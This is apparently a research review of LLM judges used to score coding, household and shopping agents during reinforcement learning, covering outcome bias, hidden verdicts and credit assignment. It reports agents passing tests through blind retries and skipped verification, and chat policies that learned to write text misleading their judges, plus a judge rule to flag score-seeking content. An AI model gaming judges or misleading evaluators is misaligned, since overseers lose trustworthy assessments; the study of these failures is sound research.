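Agents sometimes succeed despite working badly. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored 1,136 coding-agent trajectories that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% as lucky passes. In these, the agent had retried blindly, gone round in circles, skipped verification or worked in a muddled order. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The scoring compares each trajectory with other successful attempts at the same task, so it could also mark down an unusual but sound approach.

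A judge given the test result may treat blind retries as persistence if the attempt passed, or find fault with sound steps if a careful attempt failed. The process score then depends on whether the attempt happened to pass, and training on it reinforces habits that will fail more often on other tasks.

Still, a result can be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that using outcomes is reasonable when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not. This reason is weaker for agents than for physicians, because a trajectory records what the agent saw. But a judge that can't see the test result may overlook a bug that a failed test would have revealed. This matters less when the reward also includes the test result, because the policy is penalised for the bug anyway.

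Telling the judge to disregard the result would be less drastic, but may not work. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log-odds of a yes by 3.85 on average. An instruction to ignore them reduced some of the systematic bias between groups, but increased the average distance from the blind answer to 4.64. Asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without knowing them increased the distance to 9.24. Christian and Mazor did not test knowledge of outcomes, but Kapetanovic and colleagues' advice to leave earlier scores out of the prompt probably applies to verdicts too.

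### A check that neither the agent nor the judge could see

The agents in Yan and colleagues' experiment wrote regression tests, which detect a particular bug so that developers notice if it comes back. Each agent received a code repository with an unfixed bug, a description of the bug, and tools for reading files, searching and running candidate tests. The agents used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and produced 1,255 trajectories for 158 tasks in seven Python repositories.

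A regression test has to fail while the bug is present, so the researchers ran each submitted test on the buggy code to get the visible verdict. Of the submitted tests, 722 ran and failed as they should, 186 ran without failing and 232 did not run. In the other 115 trajectories, the agent submitted no test.

A test can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the bug. The researchers therefore added a hidden check that used the real fix, which the agents never saw. To satisfy it, a test had to pass with the fix in place, pass again on a repeat run, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 tests met all three conditions, 28.8% of those with a good verdict.

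The judge rated each trajectory from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the test was specific to the bug, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They never asked the judge to predict a result. The main judge, Qwen3-32B, scored every trajectory under four conditions:

- It saw the trajectory alone.
- It saw the trajectory and the visible verdict.
- It saw the trajectory and the real fix, known as the reference solution.
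- It saw the trajectory without the raw output of the tools, which left only the agent's own account of its work.

Yan and colleagues measured the scores by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one trajectory at random from those that satisfied the hidden check and one from those that did not, and call their scores $S^+$ and $S^-$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S^+ = S^-)$$

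which is the chance that the better trajectory has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A higher AUC from a repeated verdict

| What Qwen3-32B saw | AUC | Change from the trajectory alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory alone | 0.728 | n/a |
| With the visible verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (0.061 to 0.149) |
| With the reference solution | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to 0.043) |
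| Without tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to 0.050) |

A developer who picked the setup with the highest AUC would tell the judge the verdict, but the verdict alone predicts the hidden check quite well, because only a test with a good verdict can satisfy the check. When each of the 208 successful trajectories is paired with each of the 1,047 others, the unsuccessful trajectory has a bad verdict in 51% of pairs, so the verdict ranks those pairs correctly. In the remaining 49%, both verdicts are good, and guessing ranks half of the pairs correctly. A score that only repeated the verdict would therefore have an AUC of about 0.75, higher than the judge achieved by reading the trajectories.

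To find out what the judge itself contributed, Yan and colleagues first predicted the result of the hidden check from the verdict and the trajectory's token count, duration and number of turns. They then added the judge's score, which raised the AUC by 0.050 for the blind judge and 0.056 for the informed judge. The informed judge's advantage therefore shrinks from 0.103 to 0.006 once the prediction includes the verdict.

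In a stricter comparison, the prediction also included the blind score and its interactions with the verdict. The informed score then added between −0.005 and 0.027, a range consistent with no improvement. A small real improvement is still possible, but most of the higher AUC comes from the judge repeating information from its prompt.

AUC is an incomplete measure of process quality because it compares the judge's scores with the hidden check, which is a stricter test of the result. Nobody rated how well the agents had worked. A careful agent can still write a test that fails the check, and a judge that correctly gives it a high score for its process then gets a lower AUC.

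The researchers had expected the reference solution to be riskier to reveal, since a judge could compare the submitted test with the real fix. Revealing it made no clear difference for this judge. Removing the tool outputs also made no clear difference, although the 14B judge's AUC fell by 0.047. A score that changes little without tool outputs is not necessarily sound, because the judge may be relying on the agent's own account.

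The blind judge could often have worked out the verdict from the trajectory, because agents could run their tests on the buggy code before submitting them and the trajectory included the output. It seems not to have used that evidence fully, since stating the verdict outright raised its AUC so much.

### What the blind judges could tell

The table compares five judges that saw only the trajectory. The last two columns show how much each judge's score added to predictions of the hidden check.

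| Judge | AUC alone | Added to verdict and cost (95% interval) | Added to verdict, cost and behaviour counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | +0.014 (−0.011 to 0.050) | +0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | +0.020 (−0.014 to 0.060) | +0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | +0.023 (−0.006 to 0.065) | +0.008 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | +0.018 (−0.012 to 0.057) | +0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | +0.050 (0.013 to 0.095) | +0.020 |

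Only the 32B judge clearly added anything to the verdict and cost. It also added significantly more than each of the smaller judges when compared on the same trajectories. Letting the 14B judge reason first improved its AUC but did not increase what it added. The pattern also held beyond Qwen judges. In a further test, Google's Gemma 3 27B added 0.049, while smaller Gemma models added almost nothing.

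Simple counts captured most of the predictive information that the 32B judge provided. The researchers recorded eight features of each trajectory, including the number of files read, searches and test runs, and whether the agent had ever run its own test. Adding the judge to a prediction that already used these features improved it by only 0.020, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.048. For monitoring agents, the counts can replace the judge and take less compute. The counts would make a poor reward, because a policy can easily run more searches and tests without learning anything from them.

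The judge helped most where the verdict was least informative. It added 0.110 on trajectories from the weakest agent, compared with 0.020 and 0.012 for the two stronger ones. Among the 722 tests with a good verdict, 42.0% of those with above-median scores passed the hidden check, compared with 17.2% of the rest.

This could be valuable in training, since attempts in a rollout group often have the same verdict, and only a process score can then separate them. But GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and the evidence that the score helps with that comparison is weaker. Yan and colleagues found 46 pairs of attempts with the same task, agent and verdict but different results on the hidden check. The judge scored the better attempt higher in 26 pairs and lower in 9, with 11 ties. However, using the score to choose among several attempts at a task produced a gain close to zero. Some of the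 overall AUC may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which does not help rank attempts within a group. The results also depend heavily on two repositories, which supplied 91% of the tests that satisfied the hidden check.

### Counting the result twice in a reward

Process scores already help to train coding agents. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, for instance, use a rubric that rewards an agent for verifying its work, which gives the policy something to learn from where the test result is uninformative. Suppose a developer combines the two as

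$$\text{reward} = R + 0.5\,S$$

where R is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed, and S is the judge's process score from 0 to 1. If the judge is blind and accurate, S equals the quality of the process, q. If the judge knows the verdict, suppose that S is 60% verdict and 40% quality. Then the reward becomes

$$R + 0.5\,(0.6R + 0.4q) = 1.3R + 0.2q$$

The developer meant the result to count twice as much as the process, and it now counts 6.5 times as much.

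The next table applies both versions to a group of four attempts. The numbers are invented, including the 60% share, which cannot be derived from Yan and colleagues' results. Each advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | R | q | Reward, blind judge | Reward, informed judge | Advantage, blind judge | Advantage, informed judge |
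|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful success | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.48 | +0.675 | +0.72 |
| Lucky careless success | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.34 | +0.325 | +0.58 |
| Careful failure | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 | −0.325 | −0.58 |
| Careless failure | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.675 | −0.72 |

Both judges produce the same ranking, but they would affect training differently. The lucky success gets about half as much reinforcement as the careful one with the blind judge, and about four-fifths as much with the informed judge. Training with the informed judge also discourages the careful failure almost as strongly as the careless one. The informed judge therefore provides much less incentive for careful work.

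A verdict that the whole group shares cancels out, so the balance between result and process is distorted only in groups with mixed results.

A scoring formula can also cause double counting. The score that Sahoo and colleagues use to sort trajectories into quality tiers gives 10 of its 100 points for passing the tests. This is harmless when they compare successful trajectories with one another, but a developer who added that score to a test reward would count the test result twice.

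Some designs deliberately include the result in a step's reward. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) proposes giving each step a process score plus a separate term for its contribution to the outcome. A sound step in a failed attempt can then lose some of its reward. The argument for this is that a reward tied to actual results is harder to earn by exploiting the process judge. Each term has its own weight, so the developer can see how much the result counts, as long as the judge giving the process score does not know the result.

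*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) keeps the result out of the process score. A trained reward model for mathematics grades each step and is given only the problem and the steps up to that point. This model can overrate fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer, so the method subtracts the average process score of a group's wrong solutions from each of them. In the paper's example, a wrong solution scores 0.736 in a group whose wrong solutions average 0.643, so it keeps a bonus of only 0.093. The policy trained this way solved 74.9% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.7% for one trained on final answers alone with twice as many attempts per problem.

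Their subtraction would not fix the informed judge in the table, because successful attempts keep their full process score, including the part that repeats the verdict. Subtracting a separate average for the successes would remove that part. But when Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also centred the scores of correct solutions in preliminary experiments, performance fell, perhaps because right and wrong solutions became harder to separate. If a judge stops looking for mistakes once it knows that the tests passed, it may also give careful and careless successes the same score, and no later adjustment could separate them.

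## Showing the judge the whole episode without the outcome label: household and shopping agents

A developer can easily hide a test result that is one line in the judge's prompt, but an agent's later steps can also reveal how an attempt ended. To hide the outcome completely, the developer has to cut the trajectory off after the step that the judge is grading. To test the effect of this cut, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, trained agents on step scores from a judge that read either the trajectory up to each action or the whole trajectory.

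### A heated mug and an online shop

The agents worked in two simulated environments. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates a household in which an agent acts through text commands such as "go to", "take" and "heat". In three of its six task types, the order of the steps matters because the agent must clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere. In the other three, the agent places one object, examines an object under a lamp, or places two objects in either order.

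Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, an online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. The agent searches, opens product pages, chooses options such as size and colour, and buys a product. If the product is of the right type, the reward is the share of the requirements that it meets. For example, if a customer asks for two attributes, one colour and a maximum price, a product of the right type that meets everything except the colour gives a reward of 0.75. A task counts as a success only if the reward is 1.

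The judge was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. Like FxAI-DM, it answers a question with a probability and writes no text. Jev performed poorly when it chose the actions itself, completing 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks and only 14.7% of those in which the order of steps matters. When asked to put a heated mug on a side table, it often puts the mug there without heating it first.

Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which an agent stood at the destination with an object that it had not yet cleaned, heated or cooled. Given the full goal, Jev assigned 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions that would prepare it. When the researchers shortened the goal to "heat a mug", or its equivalent, the figures became 2.5% and 77.6%, so Jev seems able to identify the missing step. A judge that reads only as far as the current action could also overlook that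 step and reward the agent for putting the object down.

### Two views and two questions

The experiment combines two views of the trajectory with two questions. In the partial view, the trajectory stops at the action, before its effect appears. In the full view, the judge also reads everything that happened afterwards. The "succeed" question is how likely the agent is to complete the task after this action, and the "helped" question is whether this action made a useful contribution to the goal.

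Liu and colleagues removed rewards and success labels from the judge's input, in tests on recorded trajectories and during training. WebShop's last page displays the score, so they replaced it with a notice that shopping had ended. In ALFWorld they kept the last observation, which describes the effect of the final command but does not report success. A judge can often work out the result anyway, for example by seeing that the agent heated the mug and then put it on the table, as the task required.

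Only the "helped" prompt includes a warning against outcome bias. It contains the sentence "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress" and another saying that later success does not make a detour useful. An advantage for the "helped" question over the "succeed" question could therefore come partly from these two sentences.

### What each question separates

Liu and colleagues first tested the judge on 462 recorded ALFWorld trajectories. They used the simulator's records to label two kinds of action. A milestone completes a subgoal, such as heating the mug. A useless action changes nothing and provides no new information, such as looking around twice in a row. The table shows Jev's average scores in the full view.

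| Question | Milestones | Other actions | Useless actions | Average gap within a trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Did this action help? | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

With the "succeed" question, the judge gives almost every action in a trajectory the same score, because every action led to the same ending. With the "helped" question, its scores vary from action to action. Five other judges, including general language models, also showed a larger gap with this question.

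The judges are still unreliable despite the gap. For each trajectory with R milestones, the researchers counted how many milestones were among the R highest-scoring actions. Decider v1.2 missed 36.5% of the milestones even with the full view and the "helped" question.

To see what the full view adds, they selected the attempts from the 116 situations that eventually succeeded. Jev's average score for the first action after each situation rose from 0.41 in the partial view to 0.59 in the full view. But all these attempts succeeded, so Jev may have scored some actions higher just because the full view showed the success.

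One recorded attempt suggests that both explanations may be partly right. The goal was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug in the cabinet while it was still cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. The table shows Jev's answers to the "helped" question.

| Action | Partial view | With half of the remaining steps | Full view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
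| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Take it out again | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Put the heated mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the partial view, Jev gives the mistake, putting the cold mug away, one of the highest scores and opening the microwave the lowest. The score for opening the microwave reaches 0.66 as soon as Jev can see the agent heat the mug, before the mug is back in the cabinet, so the increase comes from seeing what the step was for rather than from seeing the task succeed. But the score for putting the cold mug away falls to 0.47 and then rises to 0.60 when the ending becomes visible. Even in the full view, Jev rates this mistake above going to the microwave.

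### From step scores to advantages

The training method is GRPO with eight attempts per task. Ordinary GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit if the only reward comes at the end. Liu and colleagues add a term that differs between actions:

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{out}}_{i,t} + 0.5\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s})$$

Here $A^{\text{out}}_{i,t}$ is the usual advantage from the outcome reward, $s_{i,t}$ is the judge's score for action t of attempt i, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score of all actions in the group. The method does not divide the centred scores by their standard deviation, so small differences between scores stay small.

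If half the attempts in a group succeed and all are about equally long, the outcome advantage is about +1 for every action in a successful attempt and −1 for every action in a failed one. If the mug attempt belonged to this group and the average score were 0.55, opening the microwave would have an advantage of 1 + 0.5 × (0.76 − 0.55), or about 1.1. The second look around would have an advantage of 1 + 0.5 × (0.23 − 0.55), or 0.84, so training would still reinforce the wasted look, but less than opening the microwave.

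The step scores matter most when all eight attempts at a task fail, because the judge then provides nearly all the information. Groups with no successful attempt are common early in training. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller of Liu and colleagues' two policies, completes 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks before training. If attempts at the same task are independent, all eight would fail in at least 70% of its first groups.

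### What the trained agents could do

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy once for each combination of view, question and environment. They tested each trained policy three times on the same tasks with different random seeds. The figures after ± show the variation between these tests, not between training runs, so they understate the uncertainty.

The ALFWorld percentages match Shridhar and colleagues' set of 140 test tasks. Order matters in 68 of these tasks and not in the other 72. The table uses these counts to combine the results for the six task types.

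| Reward | ALFWorld, all tasks | Order matters | Order does not matter | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 72.8% ± 3.6 | n/a | n/a | 56.8% ± 3.8 |
| Partial view, "succeed" | 79.0% ± 3.6 | 75.0% | 82.9% | 67.7% ± 0.5 |
| Partial view, "helped" | 78.3% ± 0.4 | 79.9% | 76.9% | 66.6% ± 0.2 |
| Full view, "succeed" | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 70.6% | 68.1% | 68.3% ± 1.5 |
| Full view, "helped" | 82.9% ± 2.9 | 86.8% | 79.2% | 71.4% ± 0.7 |

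The full view with the "helped" question produced the best policy in both environments. In that view, the "helped" question led by 13.6 points on ALFWorld and 3.1 on WebShop. The choice of question made little difference to overall success in the partial view.

The value of the full view therefore depends on which question the judge is asked. With the "helped" question, it raised success by 4.6 points on ALFWorld and 4.8 on WebShop. With the "succeed" question, it lowered success by 9.7 points on ALFWorld and made no clear difference on WebShop. A forecast made partway through an attempt can guide training because the agent's chance of success changes from step to step. But when the judge can already see the ending, its score mostly repeats the outcome reward.

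This repetition explains why the "succeed" question would add nothing in the full view, but not why the ALFWorld policy did worse than one trained on outcomes alone. The 3.5-point shortfall could be due to chance or to differences between the two studies that produced the figures.

On ALFWorld, the full view with the "helped" question did best only on tasks where order matters. This fits the mug example, where the judge needs to see later steps to understand why the agent went to the microwave. On the remaining tasks, the partial view with the "succeed" question did slightly better (82.9% against 79.2%). The full view's overall lead over that combination was 3.9 points, or only about five of the 140 tasks, so another training run could change it.

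The "helped" question also trained shopping agents to finish in fewer actions. In the full view, the policy trained with it completed 50.7% of WebShop tasks within five actions, compared with 27.7% for the "succeed" question. In the partial view, the figures were 45.4% and 33.7%. A judge that gives useless steps lower scores rewards the policy for leaving them out.

### A weak baseline and a rival without a judge

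The gains over outcome rewards are less certain than the differences between the four judged policies, because Liu and colleagues did not train the outcome-only policy themselves. They took its results from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. Agents there had up to 50 actions per ALFWorld task instead of 30, which should favour the outcome-only policy.

A better-trained baseline might remove much of the gain. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) lists newer outcome-only results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 77.9% on ALFWorld and 71.4% on WebShop. The best judged policy leads these by 5 points on ALFWorld and has no lead on WebShop. The results are similar for the 7-billion-parameter model. With the full view and the "helped" question, it reached 83.8% on ALFWorld and 73.6% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for the older baseline and 83.3%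 and 75.0% for the newer one.

Developers can also assign credit to steps without a judge. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* finds cases where several attempts at a task reached exactly the same state, such as the same page of search results, and compares the rewards that followed each choice, giving less credit when success came later. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks, more than any of Liu and colleagues' policies of that size, though it had the longer action limit. On WebShop, the better of the method's two versions reached 67.4%, below the 71.4% of the best policy trained with a judge.

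This method needs states that recur exactly, which happens often in a simulated household but may be rare in open-ended work. A judge works without recurring states, and Jev's scores cost only $22 to $30 per training run.

### How much the visible ending distorts the reward

Even with the "helped" question, a judge that can see an attempt succeed might give all of its steps some extra credit. Write the score as

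$$s_{i,t} = u_{i,t} + b\,v_i$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is the step's real contribution, $v_i$ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and b is the extra credit. The gap of 0.36 between milestones and useless actions cannot come from b, because Liu and colleagues measured it within trajectories, where every action has the same $v_i$. But in groups with mixed results, b would count the result a second time, as with the coding judge that knew the verdict.

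The effect on the reward would be small in this design. Suppose b is 0.2 and half the attempts succeed. After centring, the extra credit is +0.1 for steps in successful attempts and −0.1 for steps in failed ones, and the weight of 0.5 reduces these to ±0.05. The outcome advantage therefore grows from about ±1 to ±1.05. The effect would be larger if a developer gave the judge's scores more weight.

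Subtracting each attempt's own average instead of the group's would remove the bias b entirely. It would also remove real differences between attempts, such as that between a failed attempt that heated the mug and one that never found it. Those differences are useful when every attempt fails, so this correction could do more harm than the bias.

### Credit from hindsight

Before language-model judges existed, reinforcement-learning researchers used later events to assign credit to earlier actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure how relevant an action was to a later outcome. The method divides the action's probability given the outcome by its probability when the outcome is unknown. If an agent opened the microwave 10% of the time in some situation, but 40% of the time in attempts that succeeded, the ratio is 4 and the action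 gets extra credit.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted this to language models in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. After a successful attempt, they put the final state in the policy's prompt and measured the probability the policy then assigned to each action it had taken. Actions that scored above the attempt's average got up to 20% more credit, and those below it got up to 20% less. With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 87.0% on ALFWorld and 68.5% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for the older baseline.

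This supports the finding that later events help assign credit. But Tan and colleagues revealed the attempt's success to the policy and tested no version that hid it, so their results do not show whether revealing it helped or hurt. Their method also measures how well an action fits the ending, not whether it caused the ending.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi point out that an action can look probable in hindsight simply because it was probable all along. Tan and colleagues do not correct for this. Chakrabarti and Indurthi divided the hindsight probability by the original probability and reached 79.4% success on WebShop, compared with 75.8% for a version that used only the hindsight probability. They too describe their scores as measures of relevance rather than causal contribution.

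### What to hide and what to keep

The evidence supports hiding explicit verdicts, rewards and final scores from the judge. The outcome reward already contains this information, and Yan and colleagues found, on fixed trajectories, that a judge mostly repeats the test result when told it. Liu and colleagues masked the labels in every run, so they did not test whether showing them to the judge would have produced worse policies.

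Later actions and observations are worth keeping if the judge grades the step rather than predicting the result. With the "helped" question, hiding them would have lowered performance by about 4.6 points on ALFWorld and 4.8 on WebShop. With the "succeed" question, cutting off the trajectory worked better on ALFWorld.

It may also be worth showing the judge the correct answer. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A judge read the whole trajectory and the correct answer, then marked each search as good or bad. Across four sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way gave exactly the right answer 38.4% of the time on average, compared with 35.5% for the best agent trained on outcome rewards alone. That comparison does not isolate the effect of showing the correct answer, because the outcome-only agents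 had no judge. The correct answer reveals whether the agent succeeded, but it may also help the judge identify which search found the evidence.

A judge used to review a single decision should still see only what the agent knew at the time. An agent looking for a mug may sensibly open a cupboard that turns out to be empty, and a judge that knows where the mug was may call this step useless. Much of this bad luck averages out in training, because over many attempts the agent earns more credit for opening cupboards that often contain mugs, but it does not average out in a review of one decision.

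A compromise would be to show the judge the next few steps but not the ending. In the mug attempt, opening the microwave gained most of its credit once the judge saw one further step. Across 167 trajectories, showing Jev each action's immediate effect moved the action's rank within its trajectory by an average of 1.95 places from its rank under the partial view. The full view moved it by an average of 3.30 places. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on these intermediate views. The attempts they studied lasted at most 30 actions, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds, and an early step's usefulness may not become clear until much later.

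## High offline agreement before training: a lunar lander and chat models

Developers usually choose a judge, or a correction to one, by its accuracy on a static benchmark, which takes far less compute to measure than a training run. But Pan and colleagues write that the link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains "remains poorly understood". Two experiments, one with a simulated lunar lander and one with chat models, show how a judge can do well on a benchmark and then train a bad policy.

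### Landing on the left half of the pad

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained agents in LunarLander, a standard simulation in which an agent fires a craft's engines step by step to land it on a pad. The policies were small neural networks, not language models. Yu also required the craft to finish on the left half of the pad, a condition that is not part of the simulation's standard reward. The true objective was the standard reward minus 80 points for any attempt that ended on the right without crashing.

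The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, read the goal and the extra requirement in plain language. The eight attempts in each group began from the same state. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked the attempts still running, using descriptions of what each did from that point to its end. An attempt that beat five of the others and lost to two received an advantage of (5 − 2)/7, or about 0.43, for all its actions in those 20 steps.

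Before training, Yu gave the judge pairs in which one craft had landed on the left and the other on the right, and it picked the left landing in 98% of them. The table shows what the trained agents did in the last ten updates of each run. The last column leaves out attempts that crashed. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning method that learns from numerical rewards.

| Training signal | Runs | Landed | Crashed | Ended on the left |
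|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward, with PPO | 10 | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| True objective, with PPO | 10 | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| True comparisons at every step | 10 | 96% | 2% | 74% |
| True comparisons every 20 steps | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 5 | 0% | 100% | n/a |
| Judge, fuller descriptions | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

Agents trained on true comparisons landed 96% of the time, or 92% with the judge's 20-step spacing, so learning from comparisons was not the problem. With the judge's first set of descriptions, every attempt in all five runs crashed throughout training. With fuller descriptions, agents in all five runs learned to finish on the left, but only 27% of attempts landed, whereas Yu had predicted at least 85%. The 95% interval for the 27% figure is 32 points on either side because the runs varied so much.

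### Crashes compared with crashes

An untrained lander nearly always crashes, so early in training the judge almost never compared two landings. It had to decide which of two crashes was better, but the 98% figure came from a different kind of pair. The policy needs to learn that coming down slowly and then tipping over is better than hitting the ground at full speed, because the slow craft has nearly landed. The first descriptions omitted the craft's velocity and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge could not tell these two kinds of crash apart.

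Yu added this information and began testing the judge on pairs of crashes as well. When one crash was clearly better, the fuller descriptions raised accuracy from 74% to 78%. When the two crashes were nearly tied, accuracy was 53% with either version, about the same as guessing. The fuller descriptions met Yu's criteria for starting a new training run, but during that run the judge's labels agreed with the true ones only 60% to 69% of the time. An equal mix of clear and nearly tied pairs of crashes would give about 65%.

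If the judge gets a pair wrong with probability q, and its errors are random, the average label is the correct label multiplied by 1 − 2q. The judge's labels therefore preserved 96% of the signal for left and right landings, 56% for clearly different crashes and only 6% for nearly tied crashes.

Yu attributes the low landing rate to the nearly tied crashes, but another of Yu's experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In ordinary LunarLander, Yu reversed about 25% of the labels on true comparisons, then trained agents on them. Errors concentrated on nearly tied pairs lowered the final score only from 262 to 258, presumably because it matters little which of two equally good attempts the policy imitates. When the errors affected all pairs equally, the score fell to 70. The judge's 22% error rate on clearly different crashes may therefore explain much of the low landing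 rate. Nearly tied pairs could still slow learning if they were so common that few informative comparisons remained.

The judge's errors may also have been systematic, which Yu's random reversals do not test for. The descriptions omitted velocities, so the judge could rank crashes only by the other details, and a policy can learn to crash in whatever way the judge ranks highest.

A separate weakness in the instructions may explain some of the 43% of attempts that ran out of time without landing or crashing. In an earlier test of the judge on ordinary LunarLander, 76% of the timed-out craft that Yu compared with successful landings were already standing still on both legs. The simulation had not counted them as landed because their engines were still firing slightly, a condition that the judge's instructions did not mention. On these pairs, the judge agreed with the simulation's reward only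 62% to 66% of the time. If the same thing happened during training, the policy may have been doing roughly what the judge rewarded.

Random errors might have done less harm with a different training method. Yu also trained a second network to predict the result of each comparison from the current states of the two craft, and subtracted this prediction from the actual result. With this addition, reversing 25% of all labels gave a score of 259 instead of 70. Yu did not use it in the runs with the language-model judge.

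### Similar agreement, different policies

The chat experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as a proxy for true quality. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Direct judges gave only a score, while reasoning judges wrote an analysis first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, then trained them further with GRPO.

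The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between scores drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 when the judges give identical scores and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict, and the researchers multiply it by 100. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, $D_e$ would be about 12.5, and an alpha of 88 would mean that the judges typically differed by about 1.2 points.

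They then used GRPO to train three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The table compares each judge's agreement on 738 fixed examples with the reference's later ratings of the policies trained on that judge's rewards.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, as rated by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Improved, then collapsed |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking, as without rubrics |
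| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Very high scores |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium length | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average than with full-length reasoning |
| Reasoning, 4B, without imitation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Agreement with the reference did not predict which policies it would rate highly. The direct 14B judge agreed with the reference more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the policies trained on its rewards collapsed. Imitating the reference's reasoning raised the 4B judge's agreement by less than a point but completely changed the outcome of policy training.

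As with the study's 1.7-billion-parameter judges, the policies' rewards from their direct judges kept rising while their ratings from the reference fell. Larger direct judges allowed higher peaks and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four weights the researchers tried with the 14B judge.

The fixed examples gave no warning because other models had written the answers in them. The clinical notes had the same problem with rare, overrated outputs, but here those outputs took over completely.

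### High scores from misleading the reference

The policies trained on reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then their scores from the reference rose quickly. When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped trying to do what users asked and was writing text that misled the judge about the request and the quality of the response. This tactic worked on both the small judge used to train the policy and the much larger reference.

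The policy's misleading text even worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6% in the creative-writing section, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, but 39.1% in the section with technical questions. A second Llama policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sections. It also relied on misleading text, so switching from scores to comparisons did not remove the weakness.

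Imitating the reference's reasoning seems to have rid the reasoning judges of many errors specific to small judges, so the policies could not exploit them. It seems to have left the errors that the judges shared with the reference. Comparing judges that share an error cannot reveal it, as with the jury of five, so the high ratings don't show that the answers improved. Some of the early, slower gains may have been real, but the reference's scores alone cannot confirm that.

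### Guard rules and rubrics

The researchers had expected some manipulation because attempts had already appeared in their preliminary runs, so they marked the start and end of the answer in the judge's prompt. They also instructed the judge to check for content written to win a high score and to treat any answer containing it as very poor.

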